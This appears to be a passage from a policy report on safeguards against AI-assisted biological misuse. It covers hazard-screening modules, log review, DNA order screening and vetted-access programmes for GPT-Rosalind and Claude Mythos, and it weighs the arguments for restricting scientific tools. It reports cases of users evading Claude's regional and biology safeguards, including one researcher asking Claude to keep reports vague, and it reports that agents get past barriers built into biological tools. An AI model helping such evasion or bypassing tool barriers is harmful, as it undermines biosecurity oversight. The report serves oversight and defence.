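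The report establishes that people try to use the less capable models for worrying biology, so those models need monitoring even if Fable never answers a dual-use question. It does not prove that Fable's classifiers deter misuse, because Fable was available for less than three months of that period, while other models were available throughout. The report can also include only what the company detected.

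### Checks on what goes into a tool

A scientific agent often has to turn a request into a precise input before a tool can run. The user may write "something like this, but more stable", while the tool needs an exact molecule or protein sequence. Software can compare that input with a list of known hazards, which is simpler than judging the intent behind a paragraph of English. ChemCrow's check against lists of chemical weapons was an early example.

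In *SciToolAgent*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a broader version for an agent with more than 500 tools in biology, chemistry and materials science. They assembled a database of hazardous compounds from the public chemistry database PubChem and toxic proteins from UniProt. Each tool has a safety level in the graph that the agent uses for planning. When the agent runs a tool marked high-risk, the safety module compares the tool's inputs and outputs with the database. The module skips this check for other tools to save time.

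For molecules, the module represents each structure as a set of features and calculates three standard measures of overlap. If two molecules have a and b features and share c of them, the measures are

- Tanimoto: c ÷ (a + b − c)
- Dice: 2c ÷ (a + b)
- Cosine: c ÷ √(a × b)

The module averages the three similarity scores for each database entry and keeps the highest average. Two molecules with 40 features each, 39 of them shared, would score 0.951, 0.975 and 0.975, an average of 0.967. A perfect match scores 1, and the module flags anything close enough to 1. For proteins, it lines up the two sequences and measures how well they match.

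Ding and colleagues demonstrated the module on one reaction, between phenol and chlorine. The agent predicted that the product would be 4-chlorophenol, and the module warned that this compound was toxic and needed careful handling. Two other agent designs, which had no safety check, predicted the product without a warning.

This is useful for an honest chemist who might otherwise be exposed to a toxic substance. It is poor evidence that the module prevents deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a toxic product would learn only that they had made one. To prevent misuse, the module would have to stop the work or alert somebody else. The main evaluation, in which the agent answered 531 questions with 94% accuracy, measured how well it chose and used tools. The paper gives no error rates for the safety module, so readers cannot tell how many hazards it misses or how many ordinary chemicals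 it flags. It could flag a large number, since many useful industrial chemicals are toxic.

*Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2023), by He, Feng and colleagues, tests more directly for misuse. It introduces SciGuard, an agent based on a language model that assesses users' requests before passing them to scientific tools. On SciMT-Safety, a set of harmful requests written for the study, SciGuard gave the least harmful responses of the systems compared, and it did not lose performance on harmless tasks. Testing a safeguard on both harmful and harmless requests is the right approach, and readers would have learned much more about SciToolAgent from such tests than from a single reaction. But the comparison used models from 2023, and people who test a safeguard with their own set of requests may miss whatever they did not think to include.

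SciToolAgent's database check is fast, and anyone can inspect why it flagged a molecule, but it can only recognise hazards that closely resemble recorded ones. SciGuard can consider the purpose of a request, but its judgement is only as reliable as the underlying language model. A developer could check every risky call against the database and use a language model to judge the unclear cases.

Some products also ask the user for permission before an agent takes an important step, as ChemCrow did before starting a synthesis. This protects the user from the agent's mistakes, but it guards against misuse by the user only if the request goes to someone else, such as a laboratory manager or a biosafety officer.

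The timing of a check matters most when a tool acts in the physical world. The developer of a prediction program can still withhold a result if a check finishes late, but a cloud laboratory has to finish checking before the robots start. Makers of biological tools can build in protections, but RAND found in July 2026 that barriers in individual tools are not sufficient alone.

### Reviewing a series of tool calls

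Logs let a reviewer consider many steps together. In the laundry-enzyme project, a log might show that an agent looked up a protein's structure, scored 200 possible changes, rejected those likely to stop the enzyme working and prepared a sequence to order. A reviewer could learn little about the project from any one of these calls, but its purpose is fairly clear from the series. A useful log records the account, tool, exact input, result and time of each call.

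The longer a harmful project runs, the more chances reviewers have to detect it. Suppose a weekly automated review has a 20% chance of detecting such a project. Over 12 weeks, the chance of at least one detection is 93% (1 − 0.8¹²). If the same review wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts each week, it will flag about 11% of them at least once over the 12 weeks. Both figures assume that the weekly results are independent, which they won't be if a harmful project looks equally innocent every week or an honest virologist's work looks equally suspicious.

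When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models, including that from business customers, be kept for 30 days. It wanted the records to help it detect new kinds of attack, including those spread across many requests, and to identify false positives. The company promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

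A reviewer with only 30 days of records would see about a third of a slow project in its third month. A company could reduce this problem by keeping a brief record of earlier warnings after deleting the conversations, but that would weaken the privacy that deletion is supposed to provide.

Business customers objected to the retention rule, and Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its plan to leave the records with the customer. Automated monitoring still runs on the records, but by default the customer's staff do any human review. Anthropic said in September that it would introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no retention until the system was ready.

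During that interval, Anthropic has given up some of the records it considered necessary in June. For biology the immediate risk is probably modest, because Fable's classifier still blocks most dual-use requests as they arrive and eligible customers are businesses Anthropic can identify. Under the later arrangement, a reviewer at a university or drug company may understand a project far better than Anthropic's staff would, but may also know the person under review or prefer not to report an embarrassing case. Anthropic says the 30-day rule still applies by default to Mythos models, which can do the restricted biology.

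Neither kind of record fully covers scripts that run on a laboratory's own computers, so the laboratory would have to log their results itself.

### Screening DNA orders

Many biological projects need physical DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialist suppliers. A supplier can compare each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is a real institution with a plausible need. If a sequence matches, a trained person can ask the customer what the DNA is for before the supplier makes it.

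This check can work even without any of the earlier safeguards, which is partly why Righetti and colleagues want governments to make it compulsory. A supplier that screens carefully gets little benefit if the customer can order from one that does not.

Screening has the same base-rate problem as classifiers. Almost everyone who orders DNA related to a pathogen is doing legitimate work, such as developing a test or a vaccine, and harmful organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. But suppliers receive far fewer orders than an AI company receives requests, they usually know the customer's name and delivery address, and a one-day delay to ask a question does most customers little harm.

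To screen new designs that match nothing in the database, suppliers could add software that predicts what a protein does, but those predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar proteins. Screening also does not cover toxic chemicals.

A supplier knows which sequence a customer ordered but not how it was designed. The AI company whose agent produced the design may have a record of the process without knowing whether the user ordered the sequence. A design service could attach a signed record to each sequence, listing the program, account and stated purpose for the supplier to compare with the order. Drug companies would be reluctant to reveal unpublished work, so the record might have to confirm only that an identified customer made the design and that it passed the service's checks.

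## Limiting access to vetted researchers

A DNA supplier usually knows who its customers are, while a company that runs a public chatbot may know little more about a user than an email address. Trusted access gives the AI company some of the same information about its users. The company can then answer the same question differently for two virologists if it has vetted only one of them.

To run such a programme, the developer checks that an organisation is real and does the research it claims to do, approves a purpose, limits which people can use the model, monitors what they do with it, and withdraws access if something goes wrong. Approving a purpose is important because reviewers can later compare a user's requests with it. Withdrawal is the weakest measure because it prevents further help but cannot take back answers or designs the user already has, so it protects people only if the monitoring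 is quick.

### OpenAI's rules for GPT-Rosalind

The June 2026 system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 describes how OpenAI vets applicants. OpenAI reviews whether an applicant has a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for the model, suitable oversight of its research and the ability to control who uses the model. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, which help OpenAI reject fraudsters and people it could not trace later. Approved customers must give access only to staff who need it, remove it when the need ends, and guard against misuse by insiders.

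OpenAI relies heavily on these controls because the model answers sophisticated biology questions and refuses only malicious requests. The company also chose not to use the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models. Classifiers and account-level signals can still flag worrying activity, which specialists may then review. OpenAI can ask the customer for an explanation, narrow the access or revoke it.

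An approved user could receive a dangerous answer before anyone reviewed the request. This risk may be acceptable if a harmful project would take weeks or months of requests, as OpenAI expected with ChatGPT agent, because a reviewer could still stop it. The risk is harder to accept if one answer could give a skilled person the only thing they lacked, and approved users are more skilled than most. The benefit is that honest researchers avoid the interruptions that Fable's users complained about.

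OpenAI has widened access in several steps. In April 2026, only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could apply. By early June, the company had also created a way for selected government bodies working on public health and biodefence to get access. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the research preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. The offer to US university laboratories followed in October.

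OpenAI now also divides access into two tiers, which its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, while Research, the higher tier, is for frontier biology. Discovery uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research. Research includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a newer model that OpenAI offers to a limited set of approved organisations. Discovery customers must pass another review to move up. Because each tier now has its own biological safeguards, the June decision against real-time blocking may not apply to both.

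Approval covers a particular workspace, so a university email address does not give every department access. Customers may use the model for internal work but may not share it with outsiders through their own product or service. This rule addresses a real problem, since resellers appear in two of the misuse cases Anthropic published in September.

### Rosalind Biodefense

The strongest argument for a trusted access programme is that it lets people who defend against outbreaks use a powerful model before everyone else can. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind and help with launching a product for developers working on detection, screening, preparedness and similar defences. Qualified developers anywhere in the world can apply.

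One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens DNA orders by the likely function of a sequence. If the software works, it could catch some of the new designs that match nothing in a supplier's database. OpenAI is also working with two US research centres, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It has given access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases faster.

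The participants described plans rather than results, so the announcement is not evidence that the programme has improved any defence. The head start may also be short, as it was for Mythos 5.1 in binder design. Defenders will gain most if they use the time to build something lasting, such as a vaccine or a screening system. Some of the work is itself dual use. The Johns Hopkins laboratory's plans include characterising emerging biological threats, and others could misuse knowledge of why a threat is dangerous.

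### Anthropic's one model with two names

Anthropic gives vetted users Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Claude Fable 5 but with looser safeguards, not extra training in biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* introduced this arrangement in June 2026, when Mythos went first to participants in Project Glasswing, a cyberdefence programme. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that selected researchers would later get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on.

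That plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government and which had enrolled its first participants by August. In September, Anthropic said the programme gave life-science professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and kept all other safeguards in place. This wording suggests that some biology safeguards remain. At that point only a set of US organisations could use Mythos, but Anthropic was working with the government to include more partners in the US and abroad.

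Researchers can now apply to the programme, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The 30-day retention rule applies to these organisations by default. Eligible cybersecurity customers who already had a no-retention agreement can keep it for now, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists. Its product page does not state the criteria for approval, how long approval lasts or what would end it. OpenAI has published much more about how it judges applicants.

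| | GPT-Rosalind | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| How it differs from the public model | Extra life-science training and fewer refusals | The same model with looser safeguards |
| Remaining limits on biology | Refusals of malicious requests and review of flagged use; newer tiers have their own safeguards | Safeguards designed for professional research |
| Records | Depend on the customer's agreement; approval alone does not bring zero data retention | Kept for 30 days by default |
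| Who can apply | Eligible organisations worldwide; the academic plan is for US universities only | Life-science researchers, through the verification programme |

Anthropic's design depends more on the public model's classifiers than OpenAI's does. Anyone who got past the biology classifier on Fable would reach the ability that Anthropic reserves for vetted scientists. Anyone who got past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 would still be using a model without GPT-Rosalind's specialist training, but that training made little difference on most of OpenAI's risk tests. Neither company can therefore protect the restricted ability by vetting alone.

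A vetting mistake probably matters more at OpenAI, at least under the June rules, because no automated system would stop an answer to an approved user in time. Mythos's remaining safeguards might stop it, but it is hard to judge how much they would block because Anthropic has not described in detail what the professional safeguards allow.

### Five cases from Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The cases give an idea of the people a vetting programme would have to judge.

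| Case | Who was using Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A platform serving dozens of life scientists, many with links to civilian or military institutions | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application that prompted the investigation |
| 2 | A researcher who exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks about a virus of pandemic concern | Kept the work on two older, weaker models |
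| 3 | A customer of a reseller, seeking a grant for virus research at a state-associated laboratory | Allowed the work; Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme, studying toxins as possible medicines | Allowed most of the work |
| 5 | A researcher redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Allowed most of the work |

The grant application in the first case described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. That mismatch and the subject of the research led Anthropic to investigate further. The company banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the materials vague in official progress reports.

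Anthropic firmly concludes that the users were in regions where it does not offer its models, that they hid their location, and that some also tried to avoid its biological safeguards. It banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, which it could enforce without deciding what the research was for.

The company says it did not establish that any of the scientists meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly to protect them. It also did not show that Claude had made a weapon more likely. In the second case, it judged that the models had mainly given clerical help with analysis and study design. Overall, it concluded that states of concern are pursuing significant dual-use research and evading the company's controls, not that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent threat.

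Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presented as fact what Anthropic had described as a possibility, though it also quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the case "an incredibly nuanced situation". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic withheld the details partly because the scientists' aims were uncertain. Withholding them was reasonable, but without them outside biologists cannot check whether they would have judged the work the same way.

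### What credentials reveal about intent

Anthropic concluded from the cases that a classifier cannot reliably detect intent in technical dual-use work, and argued that trusted access programmes are therefore the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. The toxin cases support the claim about classifiers. The classifier allowed the work because it was designed to keep novices from known weapons, and a stricter one would also have blocked medical research.

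The second half is less secure, because none of the five cases tested vetting. The people involved were working scientists, and several had grants or official research programmes, which an applicant would list on a form. If they had worked in a supported country and applied openly, many might have looked like good candidates.

Researchers can be honest about the purpose of their work and still be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. A vetting officer who asked one of them about the work's purpose might have received a sincere but wrong answer, and would have learned more by finding out who was paying for the work and who would receive the results.

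Affiliation with a suspect institution is also weak evidence of risk. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

A simple calculation shows how much vetting can reveal about intent. The odds that an approved applicant has harmful aims are

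Odds after approval = odds before × (share of harmful applicants approved ÷ share of honest applicants approved)

Suppose 10,000 scientists apply for access and five have harmful aims, so the odds that an applicant is harmful are about 1 to 2,000. If the developer approves 80% of the honest applicants and 40% of the harmful ones, the odds among approved users fall to about 1 to 4,000. Two harmful applicants get in, and the developer turns away about 2,000 honest ones. If harmful applicants have the same credentials as honest ones, the developer will approve 80% of both groups, and the odds will stay at about 1 to 2,000. These figures are invented, but in general vetting reduces the risk per user only to the extent that harmful applicants look different from honest ones.

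Credentials help to show that a person exists, has the training to use the model responsibly and works for an organisation that can answer questions. Checking them also keeps out most novices and impostors, which may be nearly enough if the concern is misuse by untrained people. It is much less reassuring if the concern is state programmes, whose scientists have real degrees and laboratories.

Vetting also makes monitoring more practical. If automated checks wrongly flagged 1% of users each week, reviewers would face 10,000 false alarms a week with a million biology users, but 80 with 8,000 approved users. They would also know each user's approved purpose and could call the institution. Anthropic discovered the request to keep a progress report vague only by examining how the researcher used Claude, and an application form would not have revealed it. A good programme should therefore spend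 at least as much effort on review after approval as on the application.

Vetting should also make withdrawing access more effective. The operator in the first case could return with new identities, while an organisation that loses verified status would have to get a new identity through the same checks. That advantage disappears if an approved customer quietly resells access, or if someone who loses access moves to another company's model. The platform in the first case sent a competitor requests that Claude would refuse.

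### Small laboratories, students and poorer countries

In the invented example, the 2,000 honest scientists whom the developer rejects would probably come disproportionately from small laboratories. A four-person laboratory may work as carefully as a drug company but lack the lawyers, security staff and compliance office to document it. OpenAI expects administrator controls, role-based permissions and a process for managing insider risk, all of which cost more per person in a small group.

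OpenAI's academic plan removes some of this burden, but only for laboratories at US universities. A similar laboratory elsewhere would have to qualify through an enterprise or business agreement. The principal investigator or another designated leader has to apply for the academic plan, so a student cannot get access alone. The plan also excludes the API, which researchers need to build the model into their own software.

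Anthropic does more to reduce researchers' costs than to give them access to restricted capabilities. Its plan for scientists, announced in August, is open to academic and nonprofit institutions worldwide. Standard subscriptions are free for a year and premium ones cost $15 a month. A principal investigator must register first and can then add other researchers in the laboratory. Any researcher can also apply to Anthropic for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Biologists and chemists on these schemes could use only Anthropic's Opus-class models.

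Researchers without an institution are at a disadvantage. Anthropic's stated criteria for awarding free credits to projects included the team's credentials and its affiliation with a research institution. The company also screened projects for biosecurity, and the credits did not cover models that were closed to the public. These rules are sensible for a free program, but a talented amateur or a graduate between jobs may fail to meet them for reasons unrelated to safety.

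National policy can affect researchers who meet every other condition for access. US export controls restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the government lifted them, the technology news site DIGIT reported. A laboratory abroad that had built its work around either model would have lost access for reasons outside its control. Scientists in countries where Anthropic does not operate have no legitimate way to use Claude, and the sweep of 35 research efforts suggests that most of the research this prevents is ordinary science.

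One reply to these complaints is that the loss is often small. GPT-Rosalind's advantage over GPT-5.5 was fairly modest on OpenAI's research tests, and anyone can use the free plugin with the ordinary model. This argument is fairly persuasive for routine work but weak for a virology student, who loses both the stronger model and many of the answers that a public model would otherwise give.

Trusted institutions could also vouch for groups the company does not know. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups around the world. The programme provides free credits rather than access to Mythos, but the same partners might help with vetting. A foundation that has funded a small laboratory for ten years probably knows it better than an AI company could from reading a form. But the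 foundation would share the blame for a bad recommendation, so it might recommend only laboratories that are already well known.

A third reply, suggested by OpenAI's two tiers, is that a laboratory with a short record could start with a less capable model under closer monitoring and earn wider access later. The AI company would then not have to refuse an applicant just because it was uncertain about them. It would need enough reviewers to do the monitoring, and the laboratory would have to accept more intrusion than a large drug company does.

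None of these replies justifies lowering the standard of proof for small applicants, because if a letter from any supervisor were enough, an impostor could write one. But the companies could easily show the extent of the problem by publishing how many organisations apply, how many they approve and how long decisions take, broken down by country and organisation size. Their announcements so far include none of these figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether small laboratories are failing the checks, giving up or never applying.

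### A restricted model and a free plugin

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind only for vetted customers, but said it was sharing the free Life Sciences Research plugin and a set of connectors more widely to help researchers get more from its ordinary models. Its scientific workspace, Rosalind Workbench, also does not require approval for GPT-Rosalind.

Offering the plugin to everyone while limiting GPT-Rosalind to vetted researchers looks inconsistent if vetting is meant to restrict ability. Suppose GPT-5.5 succeeds at 30% of a set of proxy tasks alone and 45% with the plugin, while GPT-Rosalind succeeds at 35% alone and 50% with the plugin. OpenAI would then be giving everyone the plugin's 15-point gain and withholding only the 5 points that GPT-Rosalind adds. If the plugin added only one point, the arrangement would make much more sense. OpenAI has not published the comparison that would distinguish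 these cases.

The better explanation is that OpenAI vets GPT-Rosalind's users because the model answers advanced biology questions that a public model might decline. A person who adds the plugin to GPT-5.5 still faces that model's refusals and real-time blocking. If this explanation is right, OpenAI should compare GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.5 plus the plugin, keeping each product's normal safeguards on. The comparison might show that the plugin adds very little to what the public can do with hazardous biology.

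That defence works only while people use the plugin with OpenAI's models. The company published it on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so it cannot recall the copies or control which models use them. Much of the plugin consists of instructions for using databases, and an open-weight model might be able to follow those instructions too. The databases were already public, which limits the added danger. But if a future plugin included a powerful design tool, releasing it on the same terms without testing it first would be hard to justify.

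The case for restricting the current plugin is weak, and restricting it would take a useful tool away from the students and small laboratories least likely to be approved for GPT-Rosalind.

Anthropic's design largely avoids the mismatch because it restricts requests by subject. A biologist without approval can install the same skills in Claude Science as anyone else, but Fable's classifiers still send dual-use work to an Opus model.

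## The case for restricting scientific tools, premise by premise

The free plugin is a fairly easy case because most of what it offers was already public. The general case for restricting scientific tools also covers more powerful extensions, and it rests on five premises:

1. Some people or groups want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of expertise is one of the main things stopping them.
3. Agents with scientific tools supply enough of that expertise to matter.
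4. Restricting the extensions would deny it to them.
5. The harm prevented outweighs the research lost.

Supporters don't have to be certain of every premise. Someone who gave each of the first four an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would think it 41% likely that all four were true (0.8⁴). If the possible harm were very large, that could justify a restriction with minor drawbacks but not one with major drawbacks, so the case depends heavily on the fifth premise.

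### People who want to cause mass harm

Few people dispute that some individuals and groups have wanted to carry out biological attacks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that terrorists and other non-state actors had repeatedly tried, with limited success because the work is so complex (CNAS (2024)). Several states have also run weapons programmes.

The disagreement is about how many such people there are. Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen attacks in history, and that having the skills doesn't necessarily make people want to use them as a weapon.

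A rare motive could still matter if many more people became capable of acting on it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Suppose one person in a million would cause mass harm if they could. Among 30,000 capable people, the expected number is 0.03, so there would probably be none. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million, the expected number would be three. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the newly capable people might have different motives from trained scientists, but the example shows why the good behaviour of today's biologists doesn't reassure supporters of restriction.

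The case for restriction needs a separate argument for states, because they already employ experts. Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours that AI might help even Russia build things worse than anyone has seen before. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. The concern is that AI could enable sophisticated actors to do things they currently can't, and the second premise is largely irrelevant to them.

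### Hands-on skill, materials and organisation

The second premise is about why past attempts failed. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a 2026 review of historical cases, attributes some failures to the attackers' technical incompetence and the rest to police or intelligence services finding them first. Lack of expertise explains only the first group. Batalis is more cautious, concluding from the same short history that nobody can be sure knowledge is the barrier at all.

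Critics of the premise mostly argue that people lack a kind of expertise that software can't teach. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of the Soviet Union moving production of its anthrax weapon from the institute that designed it to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant had detailed instructions and samples but took five years to succeed. Its staff needed the original scientists to work beside them, and then had to adapt the procedure to local equipment, skills and conditions.

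According to Ouagrham-Gormley, some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it, and some belongs to teams and is lost when the team breaks up. An organisation's working habits can also help or hinder learning, and a secret programme tends to hinder it by keeping people apart to avoid detection. After the design, a weapon needs several more stages of work, each with its own skills and supplies, and problems at one stage can ruin the project. On this account, information is easier to obtain than the skills and organisation needed to use it. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, adds that delicate laboratory work depends on muscle memory and trained senses, which people develop by learning from mentors.

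Supporters of restriction reply that some of what people call tacit knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that is hard for one person to collect. Jasper Götting of SecureBio helped develop the virology troubleshooting test on which o3 outperformed most experts. The result initially shocked his team, because the questions were supposed to require years of lab experience. He told Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit because they can't remember so many scattered facts without connecting them to experience, whereas a model can. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly predicts that models and open-source tools will substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades to acquire.

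Both sides can find support in the laboratory trial of novices. Language models did not clearly help people finish the whole workflow, but many of the failures came from bad advice, which better models can fix, as well as from clumsy handling. Götting's explanation is convincing for diagnosing a failed experiment, but much less so for handling cells, keeping a team together or obtaining equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial too small to give statistically significant results and recommends that future studies focus on how AI helps people, not only on whether it does. Such studies would be a good way to find out which parts of hands-on skill a model can replace.

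The argument can look stronger than it is because "expertise" has more than one meaning. If it means everything a successful team knows and can do, the Soviet case is good evidence for the second premise, but agents supply only part of that expertise. If it means facts, plans and software skills, agents clearly supply a lot of it, but a lack of it may not be what stopped people. Supporters need one meaning that makes both the second and third premises true. The best candidate is probably the ability to plan, troubleshoot and use specialist software, for someone who already has reasonable laboratory skills.

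### Peppin and colleagues' review, two years later

Peppin and colleagues published the best-known sceptical review of the third premise in December 2024. They examined whether language models might increase biological risk by giving people information and plans, and whether biological AI tools might do so by helping people design something harmful. They concluded that the models and tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

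For language models, Peppin and colleagues relied on four studies in which people tried to plan an attack on paper. The earliest, with a small group of students, suggested that models could help a lot, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's study had 45 participants and OpenAI's had 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit over the internet alone. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without enough detail to tell whether it was significant. Peppin and colleagues added that a plan is only an early step, and that no study had linked access to information with success at later steps.

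Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) had already interpreted some of this evidence differently in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. They noted that experts with GPT-4 improved on all five measures in OpenAI's study, though none of the improvements was statistically significant. If the measures were independent and GPT-4 made no difference, all five would improve by chance about once in 32 studies. The measures weren't independent, because the same people produced all five scores, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. But it is a reason not to treat "no significant uplift" as proof that there was none.

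The review was more dismissive of biological tools, describing them as brittle, short of data and difficult to use without advanced skills. It said their progress was likely to be slower and less predictable than in other areas of AI. That judgement was reasonable in 2024, but parts of it are out of date. Agents can now operate many of these tools, and Claude has designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests. Data are still scarce, especially for viruses.

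The review says in its conclusion that models are unlikely to present a risk if they lack specialised biological data or capabilities and can't interact with the later stages of the work. Biological tools and databases supply the specialised data and capabilities, and a connector to a cloud laboratory would supply some of the interaction. The review's reassurance about a chatbot therefore doesn't apply to an agent with these extensions. The review also calls it "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility of future risk, and recommends paying more attention to models built for biology than to general-purpose ones.

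More recent sceptics put less weight on what models know. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina accepts that AI can lower barriers to knowledge, but argues that physical laboratory work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Viruses also face biological trade-offs that are very hard to overcome, so a design that looks dangerous on a computer may not be dangerous in practice. The July 2026 assessment by Anterola and colleagues is compatible with much of this. They found that uplift was large for information, substantial for design, and low and uncertain for carrying out the whole process.

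Supporters of restrictions can accept that assessment. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra wants protections in place before they are. A University of Cambridge group takes the middle position that the risks might not be transformative, but that AI could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. For now, the third premise is more plausible for a trained biologist who lacks computing skills than for a novice.

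### Free tools and open-weight models

Restriction works only if the people it targets can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Most biological tools are already open source. Guerra considers open tools and data a greater concern than drug companies' proprietary ones. Transformer reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was open source, so developers have not been keeping the more dangerous tools closed.

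An agent on an open-weight model can operate some of these tools, and the strongest agents can rebuild simpler ones that aren't public. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez et al., 2026) found that software barriers built into the tools don't stop current agents from using them either. Withholding an official connector to a free program might therefore inconvenience honest users while leaving a determined attacker with nearly the same abilities.

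Supporters reply that inconvenience can be a real obstacle. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, searched for a familiar protein in AlphaFold's public database and soon got lost in the results. Claude could explain the terms, but working out what to do next would still have taken a lot of work. A packaged extension removes much of that work, and people who give up easily may never assemble an equivalent from free tools. People who use a hosted product also leave records that a company can review.

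This reply is persuasive about impulsive or unskilled people but weak about a state laboratory, which has the resources to build its own tools. It will also become less persuasive as open-weight agents improve.

The existence of free alternatives is a good reason not to withhold a link to software that anyone can download, but this argument doesn't apply to a powerful new tool that nobody has released. If each developer justified a release by pointing to the previous one, the free alternatives would keep getting stronger.

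Data may be easier to restrict than software, but restricting data helps only when they are hard to find elsewhere. Guerra proposes tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most relevant to misuse. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, would go further and leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of language models' training data. He told Transformer that this would make the models less useful for some research but "very hard to misuse". Pannu and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to leave out data, in which an academic group trained a DNA model without viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the public model further on such viruses.

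### A vaccine tool with a small chance of catastrophe

The fifth premise requires comparing possible harms with research that will probably happen, and both can depend on the same knowledge. Chivers (2026) reports in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* that a Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to "create a bioweapon".

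Imagine an extension that makes vaccine design ten times faster, cutting that stage from 50 days to five. Trials and manufacturing take as long as before, so people get the vaccine 45 days sooner. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a natural pandemic that would kill 10 million people, and that having the vaccine earlier prevents a tenth of those deaths. The average benefit is

0.01 × 10,000,000 × 0.1 = 10,000 lives a year

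Suppose also that giving everyone the tool adds a probability p each year that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe, compared with a world where nobody has such a tool. If the catastrophe would kill H people, the expected number of added deaths is p × H a year. In expectation, releasing the tool prevents more deaths than it causes if p is less than 10,000 ÷ H. The break-even probability is 1 in 100 a year for a catastrophe that kills 1 million people, 1 in 1,000 for 10 million, and 1 in 100,000 for 1 billion.

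Vetted access is an option between release and withholding. Suppose it keeps 70% of the benefit and removes 80% of the added risk. The table gives the expected net number of lives saved each year if a catastrophe would kill 10 million people.

| Added chance of catastrophe per year | Release to everyone | Vetted access | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 6,800 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
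| 1 in 100 | −90,000 | −13,000 | 0 |

With these figures, vetted access is the best choice when the added probability is between about 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 290. Below that range, the lost research outweighs the harm the controls prevent. Above it, the risk that remains after vetting is still too high.

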